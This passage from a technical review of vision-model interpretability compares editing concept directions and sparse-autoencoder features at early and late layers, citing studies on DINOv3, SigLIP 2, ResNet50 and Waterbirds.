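The concepts were easiest to separate near the end of the network, but their directions were less reproducible there, so stability peaked three quarters of the way through. The best layer varied between networks. In three object detectors tested with heads, torsos and legs, it was the sixth of ten layers in two detectors and the ninth in the other.

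Mikriukov and colleagues also checked how reliably gradients predict the effect of a small push along a concept's direction. They compared ordinary gradients with gradients averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image. In ResNet50, the two estimates of the effect differed by 21% at the earliest layer tested and by less than 1% at the last. Gradient-based estimates of an edit's effect are therefore less trustworthy in early layers.

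### Editing a late concept through the layer before it

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, made the effect of an edit visible by turning the edited patch tokens back into an image. They trained SAEs on patch tokens from the second-last layer of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. To avoid adding the SAE's reconstruction error, they kept the original activation $h_p$ and added only the change in one feature:

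$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

Here $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of feature $k$ on patch $p$, $w_k$ is the feature's direction, and $\gamma$ is the factor that scales the activation. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles the activation.

The photographs that most activated one feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail in the edited image turned white, which suggested that the feature represented colour. To test whether edited images help identify what other features represent, the researchers asked a language model which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. Given examples of high and low activation, the language model chose correctly 73.0% of the time for DINOv3 features on one set of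 bird photographs. Adding the edited images raised this to 74.8%. Accuracy improved in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, usually by one or two percentage points.

The image decoder can't use the CLS token, so Gu and colleagues changed final-layer CLS features indirectly. They used gradients to find which patch features in the previous layer most influenced a CLS feature, then moved the patch tokens along a weighted combination of those features' directions. On bird photographs, combining at least 32 patch features changed the intended CLS feature more selectively than following the full gradient. The patch features influencing one CLS feature could represent different things, such as colour, shape or the presence of an object, so a concept in the last layer may have no single counterpart even one layer earlier. They studied only these last two layers, so their results don't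 establish whether edits at earlier layers would be more or less precise.

### Early edits and late edits

These experiments suggest a trade-off between intervening early and late. An early feature such as green or a curve contributes to many classes, so changing it may have many side effects. A late feature is more likely to belong to a few classes, but by then the network may have merged the concept with others or already used it to compute the class.

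The evidence for the first half is mostly indirect and comes from several studies that found concepts become more class-specific with depth. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) ran a more direct test by removing the components linked to one class and comparing the effect on that class with the effect on another. When the researchers chose components by their contribution to the output, the removals mostly became more selective with depth. When they chose components by activation, selectivity stayed flat and then fell in the last layers, although activations there correlated best with the classes. Some of the most active components worked against the class. Joseph and colleagues chose features by activation, so they may have underestimated how effective edits to late layers can be.

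Early edits may also be less effective because later layers can restore what was removed. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) studied how a vision transformer represents distance from the camera. When the researchers copied this information from one layer to another, its effect faded as the layers got further apart. They infer that the network recomputes distance across layers instead of just carrying it forward. Removing the direction that a linear probe used to read distance also increased the probe's error by 49–165%, depending on the layer. But this removal would harm the probe in any case, so the result doesn't show how much the network itself uses that direction.

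The Waterbirds experiment best supports the second half, since removing background features stopped helping in the late layers. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers took images with a visual cue, such as an object in one corner, and made a matched version of each without the cue. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched image. If the prediction hardly changes, replacing the activations there is no longer enough to undo the cue's effect. The study concludes that classifiers can keep using a cue after these activations are replaced, presumably because the information has already spread elsewhere. Editing only the original patches after that point would then fail to remove the cue's effect, but editing the CLS token might still work.

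The trade-off is plausible, but the data don't give one best depth for all concepts. The typographic test clearly contradicts a general rule against late edits, and the CelebA results at layer 11 are only slightly worse than the best. The layer-by-layer suppression results cover only one CLIP model and two attributes, and they report accuracy for groups of images, not side effects on hundreds of unrelated classes. For a new concept, testing several layers on validation images is safer than defaulting to a standard choice such as layer 22.
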